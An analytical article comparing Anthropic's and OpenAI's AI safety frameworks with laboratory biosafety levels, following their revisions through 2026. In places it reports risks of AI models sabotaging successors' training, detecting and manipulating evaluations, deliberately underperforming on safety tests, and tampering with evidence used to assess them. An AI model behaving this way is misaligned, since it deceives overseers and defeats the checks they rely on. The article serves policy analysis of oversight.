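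| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: a plausible ability to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models' abilities, their behavior, the monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research: replacing top research teams or dramatically accelerating their work | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments, better red-teaming, Risk Reports with outside review | Strong arguments about state-backed attackers, company insiders and the models' own goals |

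The 2026 policy omits nuclear and radiological weapons, which the earlier thresholds included, and cyberattacks, which Anthropic had previously listed as an ability to investigate. GovAI, which points out that the policy does not explain either omission, suggests that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to reach a catastrophic scale.

The first row is the one that still uses ASL-3. The row's threshold is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold. For models that reach it, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, along with its existing access controls, security measures, red-teaming and rewards for reporting jailbreaks.

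This sets a minimum based on what Anthropic had already built. The company may replace individual measures if the protections stay at least as robust, and it promises to publish updates in its Risk Reports. To check that the protections haven't weakened, an outsider would need to know how well both the original and current classifiers work.

The industry recommendation in the same row is similar in strength. It would probably require restrictions that are hard to bypass for long, and precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights, such as central control of software updates. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee this, because attackers adapt.

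The columns differ much more for novel weapons. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, whose security standard does not cover states that specifically target the company. But it recommends that the industry aim for roughly SL4, which is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state agencies. Anthropic could therefore keep its commitment while protecting such a model less well than it recommends for the industry.

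### An argument in place of a level

The row on misaligned AI has no ASL in either column. It concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that can access sensitive assets, act on their own, and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic expects that in the near term the row will apply mostly to models working inside AI companies. Such a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge their safety.

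Anthropic recommends that developers argue, with evidence, that their systems will not commit sabotage of this kind. While the danger is only just plausible, a developer may be able to argue that its models are incapable of it. Later, the argument would probably need more support, such as code review, limits on what each model can reach, monitoring, tests of whether a model can commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that the model does not tend to deceive people.

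Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes an argument of this type from eight main claims. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about has low expected harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Other claims concern what would happen if a model were misaligned anyway. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed.

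The claim that such misalignment is very unlikely rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, how Anthropic trained the current models, and alignment tests of those models. Anthropic judges that two of these make the misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". The overall conclusion is stronger than the conclusions from the separate lines of evidence, which is reasonable only if those lines are at least partly independent.

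Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and each of four lines of evidence halves the odds. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. If all four reflect the same observation, the odds halve only once, to 1 to 2, or about 33%.

A reviewer can tick off a list of controls but has to judge inferences like this individually, as an inspector must under WHO's 2020 laboratory manual. Three METR researchers attempted to do so for this part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the researchers did not change their conclusions during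 the publication process.

### Why Anthropic gave up the higher levels

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic admitted that its thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

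Anthropic could deal with this uncertainty in its own products by applying safeguards early, as it had with Claude Opus 4. But it had also hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Saying that a model might have reached one was much less persuasive, and the US government had in any case turned to competitiveness and economic growth.

The other main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. A single company may also be unable to put some of the necessary protections in place on its own. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that SL5 security is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining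 ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause.

These arguments do not all support the same change. If lists of controls are too rigid, a developer can specify required outcomes instead, as Anthropic had already done for ASL-3 in 2024. If tests are inconclusive, a developer can act without waiting for conclusive results, as the 2025 policy already required. Only the collective action argument justifies continuing without adequate safeguards, and it would apply equally well if Anthropic had kept the numbered levels and moved ASL-4 into the industry column. Dropping the higher levels and dropping the promise to pause were separate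 decisions, even though Anthropic made them in the same document.

### Objections to the new policy

GovAI's main concern is that the new policy drops the commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready, which GovAI thinks makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that commitment would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulation. GovAI doubts that the reaction would be the same if Anthropic acknowledged in a Risk Report that the risk was too high and defended the release anyway.

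The old promise was weaker than many people believed. From version 2.0 onward, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. GovAI already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. In its view, the important change is that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards it could relax if competitors were careless, and now starts from weaker ones it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

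Under version 3.4, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that reach the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment covers the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change, in which competitors are close and some are careless. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

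The new standards are also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic acknowledges that organizations may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact, which GovAI compares to grading its own homework. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The board and the Trust must also approve it if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other developers would create much of the risk anyway.

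Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory if the Trust asks for it. Otherwise, it is compulsory only when the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions.

GovAI reacted rather negatively at first but became more favorable after studying the policy. Anthropic kept all its existing protections, and GovAI prefers an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would not keep. It also values the Roadmap's concrete goals and the information about internal models.

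Those goals can be easier to check than an undefined ASL-4. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal that by January 1, 2027, it would find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on October 6, 2026, using an automated system. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but outsiders can at least see what it promised, when it was due and how the company judged the result.

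### The automated-research threshold in November 2026

Within nine months, Anthropic had to apply the new policy to its most demanding threshold. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept the AI R&D-5 measure of two years' progress in one. Version 3.4 has two conditions for reaching the threshold, either of which is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself, because it may speed up progress by much less.

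To meet the threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed significantly to research and the rate it would expect now without AI's contribution. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools, but the tools kept it constant. AI would have doubled the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, but the threshold would not be met because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define.

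It was also hard to test. In its August report, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

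A difference of 0.03 means little when the measurements are so uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

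Anthropic disclosed the decision in a filing for investors while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, warned that the company might meet the threshold imminently. In a second amendment, filed on November 10, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and on how fast its work was advancing overall, not on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

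The two statements are compatible, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them. But a forecast is even harder to check than a measurement. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR could not publish some of the material, including forecasts for future models.

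Under the 2025 policy, a model that reached the comparable threshold would have needed at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic would have had to define and then either meet or match with a temporary measure. In version 3.4, the finding called for the plans in the table's last row, with no higher level or automatic delay. Those plans were for ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development that AI would search for suspicious behavior by people or models, systematic alignment assessments, stronger red-teaming, and reports on all of these with outside review. Anthropic had already been working on several of them as Roadmap goals. Its next Risk Report, due by about February 2027, must discuss whether the company has crossed the threshold and whether it meets the standards it recommends to the industry.

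It is less clear whether the finding made outside review of that report mandatory. The rule applies to a report covering a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold, but in November Anthropic had reached its conclusion without naming a model. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is in the lead extends to models it will develop imminently, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

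Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day before the filing. On November 30 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The threshold had not required it. Version 3.4 allows such a pause but sets no conditions for ending it. A pause in general release also does not by itself stop Anthropic from using new models in its own research, which is where the acceleration happens.

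## Where the comparison with laboratories holds and where it fails

In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, David Manheim argues that the differences between AI risk and biorisk matter more than the similarities. A commenter named Steve replied that similarities and differences can't be tallied against each other. An anatomist would find the two of them extremely similar, he pointed out, but they probably like different movies. In Steve's view, a difference matters only if it undermines the particular point someone is using the analogy to make. Manheim agreed in principle but thought people were not being this careful in practice. He accepts narrow comparisons, such as the point that COVID-19 showed the need to act early against exponential growth, but he strongly opposes the general claim that AI needs the same kind of regulation as pathogens.

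Anthropic borrowed specific features of the biosafety levels, so Steve's test suits this case.

### What transfers well

In both schemes, precautions increase with the hazard. At the lowest level, a BSL-1 laboratory needs little more than a sink and standard safe practices, and ASL-1 required no precautions. Both schemes also exist to make dangerous work possible. A BSL-4 laboratory lets people study Lassa virus, and Anthropic similarly wrote in 2023 that it aimed to enable the safe use of powerful models, not to prohibit them.

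Both AI safety levels and biosafety levels can be lowered. The forum writer Vaniver, in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*, considers it sensible to lower a model's level when defenses improve, just as a pathogen can move down from BSL-4 once a treatment exists. But Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed a lower level if dangerous information became widely available. Vaniver objects that a company whose model leaks such information would then benefit if others published it. Risk groups for pathogens have a milder version of this rule. Bickell, in *Behind the Biohazard Sign*, lists whether a disease is already endemic in a country among the factors that affect its class, but laboratories don't gain by making a disease endemic.

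Both schemes call for precautions before the work starts, which is harder for an AI developer because training creates the hazard. A frozen tube of tuberculosis bacteria does not become more dangerous in storage, but a model may gain new abilities during training. The closest laboratory equivalent is gain-of-function research, where scientists have to choose precautions for a virus they have not yet made.

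Finally, a safety level protects people only while staff follow it. WHO cites a review that attributed most recent laboratory infections to human factors rather than equipment failures. Anthropic had a comparable lapse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company had bioweapon classifiers, but they were off for contractors for 11 months.

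### Known pathogens and speculative tiers

Biosafety officials could assign named pathogens to each level because doctors had already seen the diseases, but Vaniver points out that ASL tiers have to be speculative. Anthropic conceded this in 2023, writing that its scheme unavoidably involved "building the airplane while flying it".

An AI model has no disease record, so its developer has to infer the hazard from tests. Vaniver objects that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and that abilities may appear suddenly. If a developer keeps a model under ASL-2 security until a test shows that it needs ASL-3, the developer may find out too late to secure the weights. News of the resulting pause could also leak and attract thieves. Vaniver thinks it is safer to assume that an untested model needs ASL-3.

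One commenter replied that a developer who tests specifically for early signs of an ability should notice them, and that Anthropic's safety buffer was meant to provide that warning before a model crossed the line. The commenter saw missed signs as an engineering problem rather than a flawed assumption, because more sensitive tests could make a miss almost as unlikely as anyone wanted. Vaniver answered that some model must still be the first to cross the line. What should Anthropic do if its researchers see a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase in scale will produce an ASL-3 result? If a developer accepts that chance five times in a row, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one crossing under the weaker security is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

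Anthropic's later experience supports Vaniver. In 2024 the company dropped its sixfold buffer because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. It also moved toward Vaniver's presumption by requiring evidence that a model was safely below a threshold, which is why Claude Opus 4 received ASL-3 protections. Laboratories follow a similar rule when they initially handle unfamiliar relatives of BSL-4 viruses at BSL-4.

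The best defense of the analogy is that biology also has hazards with no record of causing disease. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 worried about organisms that had not made anyone ill. In 2018, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Urgent Need for an Overhaul of Global Biorisk Management*, scientists announced that they had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from synthesized DNA. When asked whether this had increased the risk, the project's leader said he did not know. Classifying even familiar pathogens takes judgment. Bickell notes that some countries put anthrax in Risk Group 2 and others put it in Risk Group 3.

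The reply refutes the claim that biosafety deals only with known facts, but biologists have better ways of finding out what they don't know. When a commenter objected that immunology is far from well understood, Manheim answered that it at least has accepted, if expensive, methods for settling a question. A new vaccine, for example, can go through laboratory tests and then clinical trials. Manheim argues that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it, and that even deployment gives little evidence about later misuse.

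Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, describes the problem as one of measurement. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so a developer estimates it from things it can observe, such as test scores and red-teaming results, and uses the estimate to assign a level. The measurement is reliable if different evaluators reach the same level, and valid if the level reflects the actual risk. The disagreement over anthrax is a failure of reliability. AI developers have that problem too, but validity is the larger one for them. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether tests like those behind the Opus 4 decision are valid.

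Kasirzadeh adds that red-teaming depends on the skill and imagination of the testers, who cannot try every input. Developers also usually test models one at a time, but an attacker could combine several that are each safe alone. A laboratory avoids part of this problem by assessing a planned experiment and everything that goes into it.

### Models that behave differently under test

Unlike bacteria on a culture plate, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and change its answers. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and the company's August 2026 Risk Report acknowledges as a limitation that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

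Biological tests can mislead too. A microbe grown for many generations in a laboratory may lose some of its ability to cause disease, and in 2014 CDC staff wrongly concluded that anthrax bacteria were dead because they checked the plates too soon. But testing again later or by another method will usually expose such errors. If a model can detect tests of any kind, ten tests may all give the same wrong result, so repeating them adds much less confidence than it would in microbiology.

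The problem may get worse with more capable models. Anthropic expects that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and it recommends that developers then seriously consider whether the systems have manipulated key evidence. Biosafety has no procedure for this, because pathogens don't carry out the research used to assess their risks.

### Keeping pathogens in and releasing models

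A laboratory aims to keep dangerous material inside the building, but an AI company usually builds a model to offer it to the public. The 2023 policy therefore had separate measures for containment and deployment. Biosafety levels are a reasonable guide to containment but almost no help with deployment, because they include no procedures for safely distributing a virus to the public.

When a company keeps a model's weights on its servers and sends out only answers, it resembles a clinical laboratory that keeps the specimen and sends out the result. The comparison holds for most answers, but it fails when the answer itself is dangerous, because instructions for making a weapon can do harm without the model that produced them. Published research and genetic sequences pose the same problem in biology, and biosafety levels do not address it either.

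AI can also cause harm by many more routes than pathogens can. Manheim contrasts the human body, which pathogens attack in fairly well-understood ways, with the computer systems, institutions and infrastructure that AI might affect. Pathogens also attack crops and ecosystems, as a commenter pointed out, but a laboratory can still block most infections by protecting a worker's lungs, skin, eyes and mouth. Anthropic made its task manageable by building safeguards for a few chosen dangers, so an ASL covers a much smaller share of the possible harms than a BSL does.

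Deployment safeguards also burden far more people, since an overly strict classifier obstructs biologists everywhere, while airlocks and respirators slow down only the staff of one laboratory. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Access versus catastrophe'* that Anthropic reduced the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 to cut false alarms, though it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models refuse biological requests, criticizes most policies for assuming that access is either public or private and for giving little guidance on verified researchers. Here developers could learn more from laboratories, which have long matched access to a person's training and task.

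### Which rules fit stolen weights

Pathogens and model weights can both be copied after a theft, so copying alone is a weak objection to the analogy. The difference is in how easily they can be copied. A thief who steals a small sample of a virus can grow more of it, but needs living cells, equipment and skill, and has to keep the virus alive. Someone with stolen weights can copy them perfectly in minutes or hours and send them around the world, so recovering the original files would not undo the theft.

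The more basic mismatch is that biosafety levels are mainly for preventing accidents. Laboratories deal with theft separately, under biosecurity, which WHO defines as the protection, control and accountability of biological materials and of the equipment, skills and data for handling them. WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* also covers technology and information. Biosecurity is therefore a closer comparison for protecting model weights, and RAND's security levels are closer still.

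| | Biosafety levels | Biosecurity rules | RAND security levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Accidental infection or release | Theft, loss or misuse | Theft of model weights |
| What determines strictness | The agent and the planned work | The material and who might misuse it | The attacker's skill, time and money |
| Legal force in the United States | Advice, or a condition of funding | Federal law for listed agents | None of their own |
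| Main gap for AI | Little protection against a determined thief | Assumes material that inspectors can count | No rule for which model needs which level |

Several biosecurity measures apply directly to AI companies. WHO's manual covers control of staff, information, transport, physical access and inventory, and Anthropic planned similar background controls for ASL-3, such as several levels of clearance and sweeps of its offices for listening devices. Inventory control works poorly for model weights because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so a count would not reveal the theft as it might reveal a missing vial.

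Biosecurity law also imposes a legal duty to register, which RAND's scale lacks. According to War on the Rocks' *A Guide to Getting Serious About Bio-Lab Safety*, the US register of organizations working with select agents had 253 entries at the end of 2018. A government could keep a similar, probably shorter, register of companies that hold dangerous weights, but it would be useless against copies that had already escaped. Biosecurity is also not a strong model everywhere. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* found that biosecurity rules were much weaker than biosafety rules, and that only one of the 27 countries with BSL-4 laboratories had a comprehensive law on research that others could misuse.

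RAND's security levels fit best for deciding how strongly to protect model weights, and Anthropic now uses them in its recommendations. Anthropic adds that developers need not guard their weights against anyone already bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Biosafety has no equivalent exception, because agreements between people do not change how infectious a virus is.

The choice of biosafety levels as a model matters because theft may be one of the larger dangers. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes theft and misaligned AI as much larger problems than misuse through a company's own service, and as problems companies are less prepared for. If that is right, biosafety levels are least useful for the problems developers most need help with.

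### Four levels or no fixed top

BSLs end at four, whereas Anthropic left room for ASL-5 and beyond. Kasirzadeh argues that this could let safety standards keep shifting and encourage complacency, because a developer can postpone difficult measures to a level nobody has defined. An endless scale might also create a false sense of safety by implying that safeguards can always keep up with capabilities.

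The biosafety scale stops at four because BSL-4 already uses the strictest containment that laboratories have. A still deadlier virus would go into the same rooms, whether or not those precautions were enough. Anthropic had no equivalent limit for its AI Safety Levels in 2023, because nobody knew what the strictest useful safeguards for AI would be.

The 2023 policy also addressed the charge of false safety. By promising to pause if safeguards did not keep up, Anthropic acknowledged that they might not. Kasirzadeh's objection was therefore only partly fair while that promise stood. It became much stronger in 2026, when Anthropic dropped both the promise and the plan to define higher levels, so the standard had changed, as Kasirzadeh had warned. It is harder to establish whether the open-ended scale made anyone feel safer than they should have.

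Vaniver was less troubled by the undefined top levels and thought it reasonable not to speculate too much about them while they were distant. Vaniver worried instead that the scheme might handle the move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 well and so convince people that it would handle the next one too. Precautions against a novice with a chatbot are a poor guide to precautions against a model that could disempower humanity. BSL-3 and BSL-4, in contrast, guard against the same general kind of accident, so experience at one level is useful at the next.

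As a remedy, Kasirzadeh proposes putting the burden of proof on the developer at higher levels, with larger safety buffers, longer testing and release in small stages. These measures don't require a fixed number of levels.

### Who writes the rules

CDC and NIH wrote the biosafety manual for thousands of laboratories, while Anthropic wrote its levels for itself. A commenter on Vaniver's post who had worked in BSL-3 laboratories thought the biosafety comparison was a good one but objected to this difference. The commenter argued that voluntary commitments could let policymakers appear to have acted without doing anything, and that professional risk managers should have had more say.

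The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because the biosafety manual is advisory and the NIH Guidelines grew out of precautions that scientists drafted for themselves at Asilomar. Anthropic similarly presents its policy as an example for others. In the current version, Anthropic states that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

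Public bodies are also slow. WHO published its laboratory manual in 1983, 1993, 2004 and 2020, and spent five years on the last edition. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years. Some of that speed was necessary, since a manual written for 2023 models would have been of little use by 2026. But Anthropic also used revisions to relax requirements that had become difficult to meet. An outside body could at least have separated those changes from the necessary updates.

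Self-regulation is more plausible in laboratories than in AI development because laboratory workers are personally at risk. Manheim observes that researchers generally accept safety rules because the rules protect them. An employee who skips a step may be the first to fall ill. AI developers bear only a small share of the harm if a stranger misuses their model, and they lose revenue if they delay its release.

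Kasirzadeh suggests linking a developer's financial obligations to the accuracy of its risk classifications, so that a developer would lose money by assigning a model too low a level. In *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS asks developers to define verifiable risk thresholds for their levels, which would let outsiders detect such errors. Reporting requirements also differ. NIH's rules require laboratories to report significant accidents. Anthropic's own policy requires it to tell its board about a confirmed violation that involves a material safety risk, but telling the public is optional.

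### The 2024 revision and risk groups

Anthropic separated capability thresholds from safeguards in 2024, a distinction biologists already made. A capability threshold corresponds to a risk group, and an ASL Standard to a biosafety level. People in both fields had been confusing the hazard with the safeguards against it.

The comparison fails in how precautions are chosen. Laboratories consider the work as well as the hazard, so the SARS virus needed a higher biosafety level for cell culture than for diagnostic tests. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the threshold a model reached nearly determined its safeguards. A model that reached CBRN-3 needed both ASL-3 standards, whatever its customers were doing. Anthropic had separated thresholds and safeguards into two scales, but it linked them with a table. This resembles the automatic link between risk group and biosafety level that *An 8-step procedure-specific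 risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* describes biologists as abandoning.

Version 2.0 did leave some room for context. It required intensive red-teaming for general release but allowed access controls combined with monitoring for internal use and sufficiently trusted users. The release of one underlying model as both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos goes further, since the precautions differ with the user. That is closer to how a laboratory chooses a biosafety level than anything in the 2024 table.

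Another difference is that risk groups form a single scale, from harmless to deadly, while Anthropic's thresholds cover abilities that have no common order.

### The 2026 policy and WHO's manual

Like WHO's 2020 manual, Anthropic's 2026 policy replaced fixed lists of precautions with case-by-case assessment, and both documents justified the change by the need for flexibility. Both also kept part of what they replaced. WHO has three grades of measures, and Anthropic still refers to ASL-3 protections. The old number remains a convenient shorthand. *BioTIER*, for example, describes the safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, as "ASL-3-equivalent".

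WHO and Anthropic made their changes for different reasons. WHO was cutting unnecessary costs, which *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards*, by Kojima, Booth and colleagues, presents as a way to expand access to laboratories. Much of the work had also become safer. WHO notes that PCR, which detects genetic material, had replaced the far riskier growing of live pathogens as the main diagnostic test. Anthropic changed its policy while its models were becoming more dangerous and its tests less conclusive. Its concern was that it could not meet the higher standards alone, not that they were unnecessary.

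The two documents also differ on when to stop. WHO's manual tells laboratories to ask whether they can control an unacceptable risk or whether the work should "not proceed at all". Its method considers the likelihood and consequences of an accident in the laboratory itself, so carelessness at other laboratories doesn't justify continuing. Anthropic's policy allows the company to continue partly because competitors would create much of the risk anyway.

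Case-by-case assessment works only if different assessors reach similar conclusions from the same facts. WHO asks laboratories to assess risks in a standardized way so that the results are repeatable, and the eight-step framework from 2026 is meant to make the choice of biosafety level reproducible. AI developers have no such shared method, and Anthropic and METR could read the same figures in 2026 and disagree about how plausible it was that a threshold had already been crossed.

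## OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which use tiers under other names

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie safeguards to dangerous abilities, as Anthropic does, but they rate a model separately for each kind of danger instead of giving it a single overall level. An OpenAI model can therefore have the top rating for cyberattacks and a lower one for biology.

### OpenAI's four ratings of 2023

OpenAI introduced its scheme in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy took effect. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each one.

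OpenAI planned to give each rating twice, once for the model without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its ratings with safeguards were medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were high or lower. A model rated critical without safeguards could therefore be released if safeguards lowered the rating to medium. The ratings without safeguards determined how tightly OpenAI had to secure the model's weights.

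A rise in any one category was enough to trigger these rules. OpenAI explained that abilities in different fields do not necessarily improve at the same rate. Anthropic gave much the same reason 15 months later for no longer defining complete levels in advance.

The ratings that took safeguards into account shared a weakness with the 2023 ASLs. A "medium" rating could describe a model with little knowledge of weapons or one with extensive knowledge and good filters.

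### The change to "High" and "Critical"

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, has two ratings, both of which describe only what a model can do. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a qualitatively new way of causing such harm. OpenAI said it had dropped "low" and "medium" because they were "not operationally involved" in its work, although its earlier rules had formally made "medium" the highest rating at which a model could be released.

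Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's old promise not to release anything above medium risk with its new willingness to release "high risk" models that have suitable safeguards. Part of that contrast comes from a change in how OpenAI rates models. Safeguards could lower a model's rating under the old rules, but OpenAI now judges them separately and leaves the rating unchanged. OpenAI also gave up a fixed ceiling, and now decides for itself whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

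The definitions changed along with the ratings, as the ones for biology show.

| Rating | 2023 (all CBRN weapons) | 2025 (biological and chemical weapons) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat | Gives people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
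| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone at all to create a known one, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention |

A model that could guide a complete beginner through making a known weapon counted as Critical under OpenAI's 2023 definitions, but under the 2025 definitions it is only High unless it can also do one of the two things in the bottom row. So even OpenAI's own ratings from 2023 and 2025 are not directly comparable.

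OpenAI's example of a highly dangerous threat is a new equivalent of a "CDC Class A" agent, meaning one that kills many of the people it infects and spreads easily. The category comes directly from biology, but it classifies organisms, so it is closer to a risk group than to a biosafety level.

The second category in version 2 is cybersecurity, and the third is AI self-improvement, which OpenAI separated from the old autonomy category. A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it has cut the time needed for a generational improvement to one-fifth of the 2024 time and can sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

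Anthropic's comparable threshold requires research to double in speed, and Anthropic declared in November 2026 that this had happened. A company whose research tripled in speed would pass Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's speed criterion for Critical.

OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", which it studies without setting thresholds. It did the same with several abilities that could undermine the framework itself, such as deliberately doing badly on safety tests. It removed persuasion from the framework because it decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria for full tracking. Under those criteria, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

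### Who rates OpenAI's models, and what follows

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI can then order slower studies, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory trials. It treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence, without treating any score as decisive, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, in which two executives decide.

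OpenAI's requirements for High also resemble Anthropic's. A model rated High in biology needs strong security for its weights and strong protection against misuse before release. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs both, plus protection against its own misbehavior when OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. A model rated High in self-improvement needs only the strong security, as models at Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold did.

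OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing them. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception in a footnote.

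For Critical capabilities, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified any, but wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about version 2, listed the response to Critical capabilities among the things OpenAI had yet to work out. It also criticized the framework for including too little about the level of assurance to be much of a commitment.

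### The first Critical rating

A model reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities 16 months later. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model, later released as GPT-6 Astra, met the threshold.

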